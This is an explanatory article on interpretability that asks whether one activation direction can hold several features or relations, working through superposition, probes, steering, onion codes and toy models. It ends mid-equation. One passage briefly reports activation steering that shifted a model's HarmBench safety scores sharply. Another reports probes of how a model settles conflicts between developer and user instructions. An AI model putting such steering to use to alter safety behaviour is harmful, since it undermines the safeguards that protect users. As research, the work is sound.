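# Whether one activation direction can encode several features or relations at once

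## What does it mean for a direction to encode a feature?

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or an image, into lists of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from earlier ones. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. Much of it treats a list of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space, and a property of the input, such as "the text is French", as a direction in that space. Researchers look for such directions, measure how far the point lies along them, and move it along them to change the model's output. Whether one direction can represent several properties, or several relations between things, depends first on what "represent" means, and researchers use the word for more than one kind of evidence.

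### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. When each number is the output of a separate hidden unit, that unit is called a neuron and the number is its activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running activation vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from through one linear map and writes to through another.

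This channel has limited room. By their count, a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their results. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) uses models whose streams have between 2,048 and 5,120 dimensions.

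A direction is a line through the origin of this space, specified by a vector of length 1. The dot product of an activation vector with this unit vector measures how far the activation vector extends along the direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, the activation vector (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with (1, 0), 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 with (0.6, 0.8), and 0 with (−0.8, 0.6). It therefore lies wholly along (0.6, 0.8) and is orthogonal, or perpendicular, to (−0.8, 0.6). A negative dot product would mean the vector was on the direction's negative side.

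A neuron's activation is the dot product of the layer's activation vector with one coordinate axis, so saying "this neuron represents curves" is making a claim about one particular direction. In the residual stream, the coordinate axes have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour.

### The linear representation hypothesis

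The geometric picture goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it in the form that most later work uses. If the n features of an input have the values x₁ to xₙ, and each feature has its own vector w, then the activation vector is

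h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

A feature here is any property of the input whose value the network represents. It can be a complicated function of the input, but the activation vector must be a linear function of the feature values.

Chris Olah, one of the co-authors, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording had mixed up two claims. The first is that every feature occupies a single dimension. The second, which Olah considers deeper, is that features behave linearly in two ways. The vector for several features together is the sum of their separate vectors (composition as addition), and a stronger feature gives a longer vector along the same line (intensity as scaling). If "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal" has (0, 1), a slightly formal French text might give (1, 0.5) and a very formal one (1, 2). Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which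 takes two dimensions. This counts against the first claim but not necessarily the second, though experiments on recurrent networks have found exceptions to the second as well.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They object that "some features are directions" is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". They think a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data.

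Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello. Classifiers for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. This matters for counting the features in a direction, because the same activations can seem to encode colour poorly or ownership well, depending on which features the researcher tests for.

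### Three questions that look alike

Saying that one direction encodes several features can mean that the features all lie on exactly the same line. Suppose two features, with values x₁ and x₂, both have the direction (1, 0). The activation vector is then (x₁ + x₂, 0), and a first coordinate of 3 could come from values of 1 and 2 or from 3 and 0. Only the sum of the two values can be recovered from the vector, unless something else restricts them.

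It can also mean that features have different directions that overlap. Two directions overlap when their dot product is not zero. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.6. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a network has more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. Superposition is the storage of features on overlapping directions from which they can still be recovered.

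The question may instead be whether one neuron responds to several apparently unrelated features, which would make it polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough to produce polysemantic neurons, though researchers often take such neurons as a sign of superposition.

Suppose two neurons encode "French" along (1, 0) and "formal" along (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features, so the neurons become polysemantic. The features remain separate because the dot product of their directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Reading along (0.71, 0.71) therefore still returns the value of "French", whatever the value of "formal".

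If two feature directions overlap, meaning their dot product is nonzero, at least one coordinate must be nonzero in both, and the neuron at that coordinate responds to both features. Overlapping directions therefore always produce polysemantic neurons, although finding such neurons is poor evidence that the directions overlap.

### Write directions and read directions

A feature's write direction is the vector added to the activation when the feature is present. Its read direction is the vector whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's value. The two can differ, so overlap between features' write directions does not necessarily cause errors.

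Suppose feature 1 has write direction (1, 0) and value 2, and feature 2 has write direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The activation vector is 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Reading feature 1 along its own write direction gives 5 instead of 2, because feature 2 adds interference of 3. Reading feature 1 with (1, −0.75) gives 5 − 3 = 2, and reading feature 2 with (0, 1.25) gives 5. These two read directions give exact answers for any pair of values, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's write direction.

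*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) builds its theory on this distinction. It shows that each feature's read direction must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' write directions. The write directions can be almost parallel to one another, and a feature's read direction can be almost perpendicular to its own write direction. The distinction also clears up a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild activation vectors from a long list of learned directions. A sparse autoencoder has one vector for detecting each feature and another for rebuilding it, and neither has to be the feature's "true" direction.

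Such arrangements can amplify random noise in the activations. Both read directions in the example have length 1.25, so they can make the noise up to 1.25 times as large. If the write directions were (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), reading feature 1 exactly would require the vector (1, −9.95), which can multiply noise by as much as ten. Garg and colleagues prove that when all vectors have a length near 1 and the reading error is tiny, read and write directions coincide and different features are close to orthogonal.

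Reading every combination of values exactly also requires at least as many dimensions as features. If a third feature is added to the plane with the write direction (0, 1), the read direction for feature 2 would have to be orthogonal to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the zero vector is. No other method of reading can always recover the values either, because feature 2 alone at 1 gives the same activation, (0.6, 0.8), as feature 1 at 0.6 and feature 3 at 0.8 together.

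The general argument uses the table of dot products between all n read directions and all n write directions. Exact reading requires ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so the table must have n independent rows. Dot products of vectors with d coordinates can produce at most d independent rows, so exact reading is impossible when n is greater than d.

The three features can still be read approximately, or exactly if only certain combinations of them occur. If only one is ever active at a time, the activations fall on three distinct lines, and a nonlinear rule can tell them apart. Small networks trained on rarely active features learn to exploit this.

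### Three tests of encoding

In a trained network, researchers have to find a direction and then show that it encodes the feature they think it does. There are three tests for this: whether the feature can be read from the activations, whether changing the activations along the direction changes the model's behaviour to match, and whether the network itself writes the feature there in ordinary operation and uses it later. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and they criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

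For the first test, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but little more. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found in controlled synthetic tests that probes recovered properties with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that some concepts could be read reliably inside the model, but removing or imposing them did not change the output of the component that estimates a neutrino's direction of travel.

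*Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but not conclusive evidence that the information is absent. The evidence is weaker if all the probes were linear. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the best linear probe recovers half of a feature's variance and a simple nonlinear one recovers nearly all of it, provided the features are rare.

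The second test is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A good probe can make a bad steering vector. In the two-feature example, adding the write direction (1, 0) raises feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, but adding the read direction (1, −0.75) raises feature 1 by 1.56 and lowers feature 2 by 0.94.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al., 2026) reports a wide gap between predicting behavior and steering it in Llama-3.1-8B. The model received conflicting instructions from the developer and the user, such as one to answer in JSON (a data format) and another to answer in plain prose. Probes predicted which instruction it would follow with up to 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording style. Three standard ways of fitting the probe gave directions with little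 in common. On a subset of four conflicts, steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the developer from 13.2% to only 15.6%, while steering with the average of four separately trained probes raised it to 53.0%. Because the more effective vector was also made from probes, the difference between reading activations and writing to them cannot fully explain the gap. The steering result covers only one model.

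Steering can also change a model's output substantially. Srivastav took the direction that best separates English from Chinese activations in Qwen 3.5-2B and added it at layer 18 while the model answered English prompts. The share of Chinese characters in the output rose to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports similar effects for directions that stand for moral categories, but calls its causal evidence preliminary because it lacks a comparison with random vectors. Srivastav's experiment included that comparison, but its push was five times the average distance between English and Chinese activations along the axis. The result therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model normally chooses its language that way.

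The third test requires changing the network's own activations. Srivastav removed the language component from activations that would have led to Chinese output. This had little effect in early and middle layers, but at the last layer it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this one axis. A more selective method is to replace the component with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as it would if the inputs differed only in that feature.

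The philosopher Harding also requires that the activations be able to misrepresent the property, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises. For example, they could indicate a plural subject when the sentence has a singular one. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer can use a feature without recovering its value precisely.

The number of features a direction encodes can therefore depend on how we test for them. If French text and accented letters nearly always occur together in the data, a probe will read both from the same direction, even if the network writes only one of them there and later layers use only that one.

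## Can several features share exactly the same direction?

If two features have the same write direction, or exactly opposite ones, the network stores both in a single number. If the features can take any values, that number isn't enough to recover both. But many features are either present or absent, and most are absent most of the time. Either restriction can allow a second feature to share the same line.

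### Opposite sides of a line

Suppose two independent features each have the value 1 when present, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The network writes feature 1 on the positive side of a line and feature 2 on the negative side, so it stores the number

h = x₁ − x₂.

Shi and colleagues work through this case. The number h is 1 when only feature 1 is present, −1 when only feature 2 is present, and 0 when neither or both are present. A ReLU, the standard nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Reading feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h) therefore gives the right answer unless both features are present, in which case both are read as absent.

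With p = 0.05, the features coincide on only 0.25% of inputs, so the mean squared error for each is p² = 0.0025. The usual score for such a reading is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. It equals 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The variance here is p(1 − p) = 0.0475, so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p) ≈ 0.947.

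The score approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A network could instead store feature 1 alone and treat feature 2 as always absent. Its total error would be p = 0.05, ten times the total of 2p² = 0.005 when both features use the shared line. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. For feature 1, the best choice is h/2 + p. At p = 0.05, this gives 0.55 when feature 1 is present alone, 0.05 when neither feature is present, and −0.45 when feature 2 is present alone. Its R² is 1/2 however rare the features are, because feature 2 changes the output as much as feature 1 does. The ReLU decoder has a higher R² only when p is below 1/3, and its R² falls to 0 at p = 1/2.

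This ceiling applies to reading a value, and a linear classifier can avoid it by putting a threshold on h. The rule "feature 1 is present if h is above 0.5" is wrong only when both features are present, which happens 0.25% of the time in the example. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same line encodes the feature if one scores a linear probe by R² and the other by accuracy.

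### Different strengths on the same side

Both features can also lie on the positive side if one of them counts double:

h = x₁ + 2x₂.

The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so both features can be recovered exactly even when they are both present. If h is above 1.5, feature 2 is present, and subtracting 2 leaves feature 1. A network layer can recover both with two ReLUs, because ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2) equals x₂ for all four values, and h − 2x₂ then gives x₁.

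No single threshold can classify feature 1 perfectly, because it is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2. If each feature is present half the time, the best threshold classifies feature 1 correctly on 75% of inputs. The best linear fit has an R² of 1/5 for feature 1 and 4/5 for feature 2. These add up to 1, as the two scores of 1/2 did in the opposite-sides code.

This holds for any number of independent features on one line. Let feature i have weight aᵢ and variance vᵢ, so that h = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Because the features are independent, the variance of h is the sum of the separate contributions, a₁²v₁ + … + aₙ²vₙ. The R² of the best linear reading is the squared correlation between the feature and h. Their covariance is aᵢvᵢ, which gives

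R²ᵢ = (aᵢvᵢ)² / (vᵢ · Var(h)) = aᵢ²vᵢ / (a₁²v₁ + … + aₙ²vₙ).

Each score is the feature's share of the variance of h, so the scores add up to 1. In the doubled code with p = 1/2, each feature has variance 0.25, so feature 1 contributes 0.25 and feature 2 contributes 1 to a total of 1.25. Ten equally strong features with equal variances would each score 1/10. A network can make one feature easier to read linearly by giving it more weight, but this lowers the other features' combined score by the same amount.

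Features that depend on each other can be read more accurately from a shared direction than independent ones. If two features have equal variance, a correlation of ρ, and equal weights of the same sign, each has an R² of (1 + ρ)/2. At a correlation of 0.9, as French text and accented letters might have, both scores are 0.95. They add up to more than 1 because the features carry mostly the same information. In the extreme case, exactly one of two opposite features is always present, so the direction only has to store one fact, and a linear decoder can read both features perfectly.

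### How many levels fit into one number

The weights can keep doubling to 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each added feature doubles the number of levels the decoder must tell apart, so n on/off features need 2ⁿ levels. A real number of unlimited precision could hold any number of features, so the size of a layer alone sets no limit. For limited precision, Shi and colleagues count at most 1 + 2R/δ levels in a coordinate that ranges from −R to R and whose distinguishable values are at least δ apart. A range from −10 to 10 with steps of 0.1 gives 201 levels, enough for seven on/off features (128 combinations) but too few for eight (256).

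Number formats set a similar limit. Many networks compute in bf16, which uses 16 bits per number, so one coordinate can distinguish at most 2¹⁶ combinations. The simple doubling code works for only eight features, which use the numbers from 0 to 255, because bf16 can't represent every whole number above 256 exactly.

Noise usually limits the number of usable levels before the format does. Suppose the levels are 1 apart and h has normally distributed noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise pushes h past the halfway point to a neighbouring level less than once in a million readings. With a standard deviation of 0.25 this happens about 5% of the time, and with 0.5 about a third of the time. Interference from features on other, overlapping directions has a similar effect, so a layer with many overlapping features has fewer usable levels on each direction.

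Adding dimensions increases capacity much more efficiently than adding levels of strength along one direction. With d coordinates, the number of distinguishable combinations is the number of levels raised to the power d, so twice as many coordinates can hold twice as many on/off features. Doubling the number of features on a single line requires squaring the number of levels. Encoding features in activation strength should therefore be most useful when a network is short of dimensions.

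### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found such a code in networks that had not been instructed to learn it. They used gated recurrent units, which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their information about it in a single activation vector. Learned gates control how much of each new token enters the vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions on a million sequences, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences perfectly.

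They then tested three explanations of how the networks stored the symbols. The first was that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions. The second was that each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own set. The third was that a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its scale shows its position. For each explanation, they edited the final activation vector to change the stored sequence, let the unaltered network continue, and counted how often it produced the intended output.

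| Dimensions | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Same directions at different scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, only the explanation based on scale works. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the positions form layers that the network peels off one by one. Suppose the first symbol has a scale of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. If the symbol c occurs in the second and third positions, its direction carries 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. The answers to "is c second?" and "is c third?" lie on exactly the same line, as in the doubled code above.

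The network decodes the vector one symbol at a time, starting with the one that has the largest scale. That symbol dominates the vector, so the network outputs it. The output becomes the next input, which the network uses to remove the symbol from the vector, and the symbol with the next largest scale then dominates. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the 64-dimensional networks. The probes designed to read all positions at once failed, including a nonlinear one, and so did a recurrent probe that did not receive its own previous outputs. A probe designed to remove the symbols one by one reached 98% accuracy. If the researchers had tried only the ordinary probes, they might have concluded that the information was missing.

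These networks provide good evidence of encoding on all three tests. The peeling probe recovers the symbols. Editing the vector changes the symbols, and accuracy in the 64-dimensional network fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers held fixed two of the learned numbers that tie scale to position. The networks also produce the code themselves. In the 64-dimensional network, all gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, so each new symbol gets a smaller scale. In the 1,024-dimensional network, individual gates shut sharply at different times, so each position has its own coordinates.

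However, the edit based on scale also works in the large networks, where separate directions explain the behaviour at least as well. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit combines many gradual gates to imitate the sharp ones closely enough. A successful edit therefore does not prove that a network uses a magnitude code, and the evidence that the small networks use one depends just as much on the failure of the alternatives.

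They attribute the difference to a lack of room. Separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would require nearly 300 distinguishable directions in a 64-dimensional space, whereas the onion code needs only 30. They suggest that large language models could face a similar shortage, since these models also handle far more features than they have dimensions, but the researchers did not test any. The onion code suits sequences that the network retrieves in order or in reverse, but it cannot give access to an arbitrary position. The networks learned the code easily even in low-precision bf16, possibly because many coordinates held redundant copies. The researchers do not know how long a sequence could become.

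### Two-sided features in language models

For language models, much of the evidence about the two sides of a line comes from sparse autoencoders. Most designs allow each learned direction to contribute only a positive amount. If a model puts "male" and "female" on opposite sides of one line, such an autoencoder has to learn two opposite directions or lose one side. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that three common designs share this restriction because each amounts to one step of a standard optimisation method that forbids negative amounts.

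Their alternative, AbsTopK, removes the restriction. TopK, a common autoencoder, keeps a fixed number of the largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK instead keeps the amounts with the largest absolute values. With the amounts 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 and a limit of two, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. The difference matters most when a strong negative amount carries information that the positive ones do not. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later paper that builds on this design, notes that negative amounts effectively double the capacity of the list without adding parameters.

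Zhu and colleagues trained autoencoders of each kind on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B. In pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK entry had a positive amount for "man" and a negative amount for "woman". Steering with AbsTopK entries at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B raised the model's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3, and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.3 to 75.9. Steering with TopK gave 78.2 on HarmBench and 75.2 on MMLU. A simpler vector, the difference between the average activations of two labelled groups of examples, did about as well as AbsTopK, with 80.6 on HarmBench and 75.8 on MMLU.

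These reading and steering results support two-sided directions as a compact description of the activations, but the differences in steering are small, and a compact description need not match what the model does. "Man" and "woman" are also an easy case because they rarely apply to the same word, so the ambiguity at zero hardly ever arises. They could equally be described as two values of a single feature. An AbsTopK entry could also combine two unrelated features that rarely occur together, since training only favours reconstructing activations accurately from few entries. Small networks trained on rare features do learn such opposite pairs.

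A model can also use only one side of a line. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John. Only the neuron's negative activations get through its gate, so it always adds the opposite of its output vector.

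### Different ranges for different concepts

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for something closer to a magnitude code in Llama-3.2-3B and three older language models. They recorded the values of individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of a layer's activation vector, on labelled texts such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology. Each neuron's values formed a bell curve for each topic, and in the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves had different centres and limited overlap. In one neuron, typical science and technology articles lay in the middle of that topic's range, articles near the upper end also had business content, and some near the lower end touched on sports or world affairs.

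The researchers then tried to erase one concept at a time. Changing a coordinate only when its value fell in the concept's range damaged other concepts less than blocking the whole coordinate did, by up to 25 percentage points, and by 14 points in Llama. Some of this advantage is built into the method, which leaves all values outside the range unchanged.

The finding is weaker evidence for shared lines than the onion code is. Each article has only one label, so the coordinate never has to hold two topics at once, as h = x₁ + 2x₂ does. Shifted bell curves would also appear if each topic had its own direction and the coordinate picked up a different amount of each. The curves overlap least in the coordinates chosen for their strong responses and more in the rest, and they overlap completely in some coordinates that respond to several concepts. The erasure experiment shows that the ranges are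 useful for intervening on a model, but not that later layers read different topics from different ranges.

### One steering vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested the strict case directly by steering common language models. Hewitt used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains the models, to learn a steering vector that would make the desired responses more likely. The objective also included a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Such a penalty normally keeps the steered model close to its usual behaviour. In one of the four tasks, the steered model had to produce responses that another language model would judge negative in sentiment, for example when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

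Hewitt found a single vector that steers for four different tasks, but only one at each of four strengths. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a longer vector in the same direction should mean more of the same feature. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. This contradicts the claim that features combine by addition.

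Ordinary network components can produce both effects. If α is the strength of the added vector, ReLU(α − 1) − 2·ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3) equals 1 at α = 2 and 0 at α = 1 and α ≥ 3. A layer with several such combinations could trigger a different behaviour at each strength. For two vectors with strengths a and b, ReLU(a − b) responds to the first alone, ReLU(b − a) to the second alone, and ReLU(a + b − 1) only to both together. These are toy circuits, and Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but the circuits show that a single direction can have different effects at different strengths.

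Transformers can also turn differences in steering strength into differences in direction. Their layers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, so the direction of the whole activation vector is what matters. If that vector has length 10, adding an orthogonal steering vector of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, and adding one of length 30 in the same direction turns it by about 72 degrees. Four strengths along one line therefore reach the next layer as four different directions. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* likewise separates the change in angle from the change in length, and finds that steering methods differ mainly in how they couple the two.

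### Does the model write such vectors itself?

Hewitt anticipates the objection that the optimised vectors are not natural. Gradient descent can adjust every coordinate of a steering vector, of which there are thousands in the previous section's models, and can settle on any combination that produces the desired response in later layers. The model may never produce such activations when it reads ordinary text. If so, the experiments show how later layers respond to unusual input, and the model's own features could still behave linearly.

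Other work on steering gives this objection some support. *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* describes criticism that adding vectors can change the length of the activations considerably, push them outside their usual range and so degrade the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activation differences between training examples point in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour are well separated. The effect of a vector made from the model's own activations thus seems to depend on an existing coherent direction, whereas a vector learned by gradient descent does not have to start from one.

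Hewitt disagrees that other vectors are more natural than those learned by gradient descent. Averages of activations are also odd objects in such a high-dimensional space, and it is unclear why an entry from a sparse autoencoder should count as a basic feature. Vectors learned by gradient descent also steer better, with less damage to text quality and fewer side effects. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction is critical to define it formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

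The reply is convincing as a criticism of the usual alternatives, but better steering is not evidence that the model uses a vector in normal operation. The test of normal use is at least the start of a definition. One could collect ordinary text that leads to each of the four behaviours without steering, and check whether the model's activations lie at four matching distances along Hewitt's vector. One could then replace only the component along that vector with its value from another text and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The small recurrent networks nearly meet this standard, because the edits follow scales that the networks' own gates produce. Hewitt's steering experiments show that one line can control several behaviours, but they do not show that the model stores several features there.

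Even the weaker claim matters for controlling a model. A vector that produces the right behaviour at one strength may produce an unrelated one at another, and two vectors that work separately may fail when combined. Hewitt argues only that researchers should not rely on directions behaving linearly without testing each intervention, and does not deny that some do.

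## Why do networks give different features overlapping directions?

A network with more features to represent than dimensions must either leave some out or let their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues built a small network to study this tradeoff, and most later theory starts from that network.

### The toy model

The researchers generate the features artificially, so they know the true value of each one. On every input, each of the n features is 0 with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The activation vector h is the sum of the write directions w₁ to wₙ, each multiplied by its feature's value, or h = Wx for short, where the columns of the table W are the write directions. The vector h has only d coordinates, fewer than the number of features. The network then tries to recover every feature from h. It reads each one along its own write direction,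 adds a constant called the bias, and applies a ReLU:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), or x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) for all features at once.

The loss is the average of I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Training adjusts the write directions and biases to lower the loss. No term in the loss rewards overlap, so any overlap that training produces is there because it reduces the error.

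Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. Its reading is correct if its write direction has length 1 and its bias is 0. The reading of any other feature j should be 0, but it is ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ). With no bias, an overlap of 0.3 gives a false reading of 0.3, while an overlap of −0.3 gives 0, which is correct. A bias of −0.3 would remove the false reading, but it would also lower the reading when feature j is present. The trained networks partly compensate for this with longer write directions.

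Without the ReLU, negative overlaps cause as much error as positive ones, and storing more than d features never reduces the total error. Such a network stores the d most important features and outputs the average value for the rest. With the ReLU, a network can store extra features with little error as long as few of them are active together. If two features with an overlap of −0.3 are both active at 1, each reading drops to 0.7, and the ReLU doesn't correct this.

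### A dimension of its own, a shared one or none

When a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, the number it stores depends on how rarely the features are active. If they are always active, the two most important features get a dimension each and the network does not store the other three. When each feature is active with probability p = 0.2, the four most important features form two opposite pairs, and the fifth is not stored. At p = 0.1, the network stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a larger test with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features started sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones joined them only when features became even rarer.

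The effect of importance can be calculated by hand for two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability p, its active values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and its error is weighted by its importance. Storing the features in opposite directions gives a mean squared error of p²/6 per feature before weighting, because each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values whenever both features are active. Storing only feature 1 and guessing the average of feature 2 gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, multiplied by the importance of feature 2. If both features have an importance of 1, sharing the dimension gives the lower total error when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. If feature 2 has an importance of only 0.1, p must be below 0.16.

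Elhage and colleagues checked this case by training ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity. As either one changed, the second feature switched abruptly between having no direction, sharing the line with the first feature, and having the line to itself. The switches are abrupt because the arrangements are distinct, and the one with the lowest loss changes where their losses cross.

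However, their list of arrangements was incomplete. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published with the original paper, in which Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for a version without biases. When both features are important and often active, the best network can put them on the same side of the line, each with a weight of about 0.71, so that both readings are the average of the two values. For features that are always active, this gives a total error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for storing one feature and reading the other as 0. Two independent features can thus share exactly the same direction because they are common, even though the network can no longer tell them apart.

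### What share of a dimension does a feature get?

Networks trained on many equally important features arrange them in regular patterns. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. Over a wide range of sparsity levels, the networks stored two features per dimension, pointing in opposite directions. At other levels, groups of features formed triangles, pentagons and three-dimensional shapes such as tetrahedra.

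To compare these shapes, the researchers defined the share of a dimension that feature i gets:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / [(wᵢ·w₁)² + (wᵢ·w₂)² + … + (wᵢ·wₙ)²].

The denominator includes the feature's product with itself. A feature that is orthogonal to all others therefore has a share of 1, and every overlap lowers it. If all directions have length 1, the shares are easy to compute:

- In an opposite pair, the overlap is −1, so each share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
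- In a triangle, the directions are 120 degrees apart and each overlap is −1/2, so each share is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, each feature overlaps its two neighbours by 0.309 and the two others by −0.809. The squares add up to 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each share is 2/5.

The triangle has no positive overlaps, so the network can recover a single active feature exactly without a bias. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel out, and the activation vector is the same as when none is active. The pentagon fits five features in the same plane, but neighbouring features cause false readings that the network has to suppress with negative biases.

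Different shapes often occupy mutually orthogonal parts of the space. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then gets 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets 1/2, rather than all five getting 3/5. The triangle's features don't interfere with the pair's, which limits how many errors can add up when one feature is read.

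In these examples the shares add up to the number of dimensions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that they can never add up to more. Each feature has a list of dot products with all n features. In the triangle, the list for feature 1 is (1, −1/2, −1/2). These lists are points in n-dimensional space, but they all lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions because the feature vectors have only d coordinates. The share Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between the i-th list and the i-th coordinate axis. It can't exceed the squared length of the projection onto the subspace of the unit vector along that axis. Over all n axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most d.

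Some arrangements don't use all the available room. The directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have shares of about 0.74, 0.50 and 0.61, which add up to 1.85, below the limit of 2. The shares reach the limit only if the directions spread evenly within each orthogonal part of the space.

The limit extends a result for independent features on a single line, where the R² scores of their best linear readings add up to 1. If features are uncorrelated and equally variable, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature and its reading before the bias and ReLU. It doesn't measure how well the complete network recovers the feature. For example, each feature in an opposite pair has a Cᵢ of 1/2 whether it is common or rare, but the ReLU lets the network recover it almost perfectly when it is rare.

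### When does sharing pay?

Because the total is fixed, a network can give one feature a larger share of the dimensions only by giving other features less. Scherlis and colleagues consider how much the loss falls when a feature's share grows slightly. If each further increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, the network does best by spreading its dimensions over many features. If each increase reduces the loss by more, the best network gives whole dimensions to a few features and nothing to the rest.

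To calculate this exactly, they changed the task. Their network doesn't have to recover the features. It must compute a single number, v₁x₁² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, by adding up the squared activations of only d neurons. They assume that the features are independent and identically distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is then

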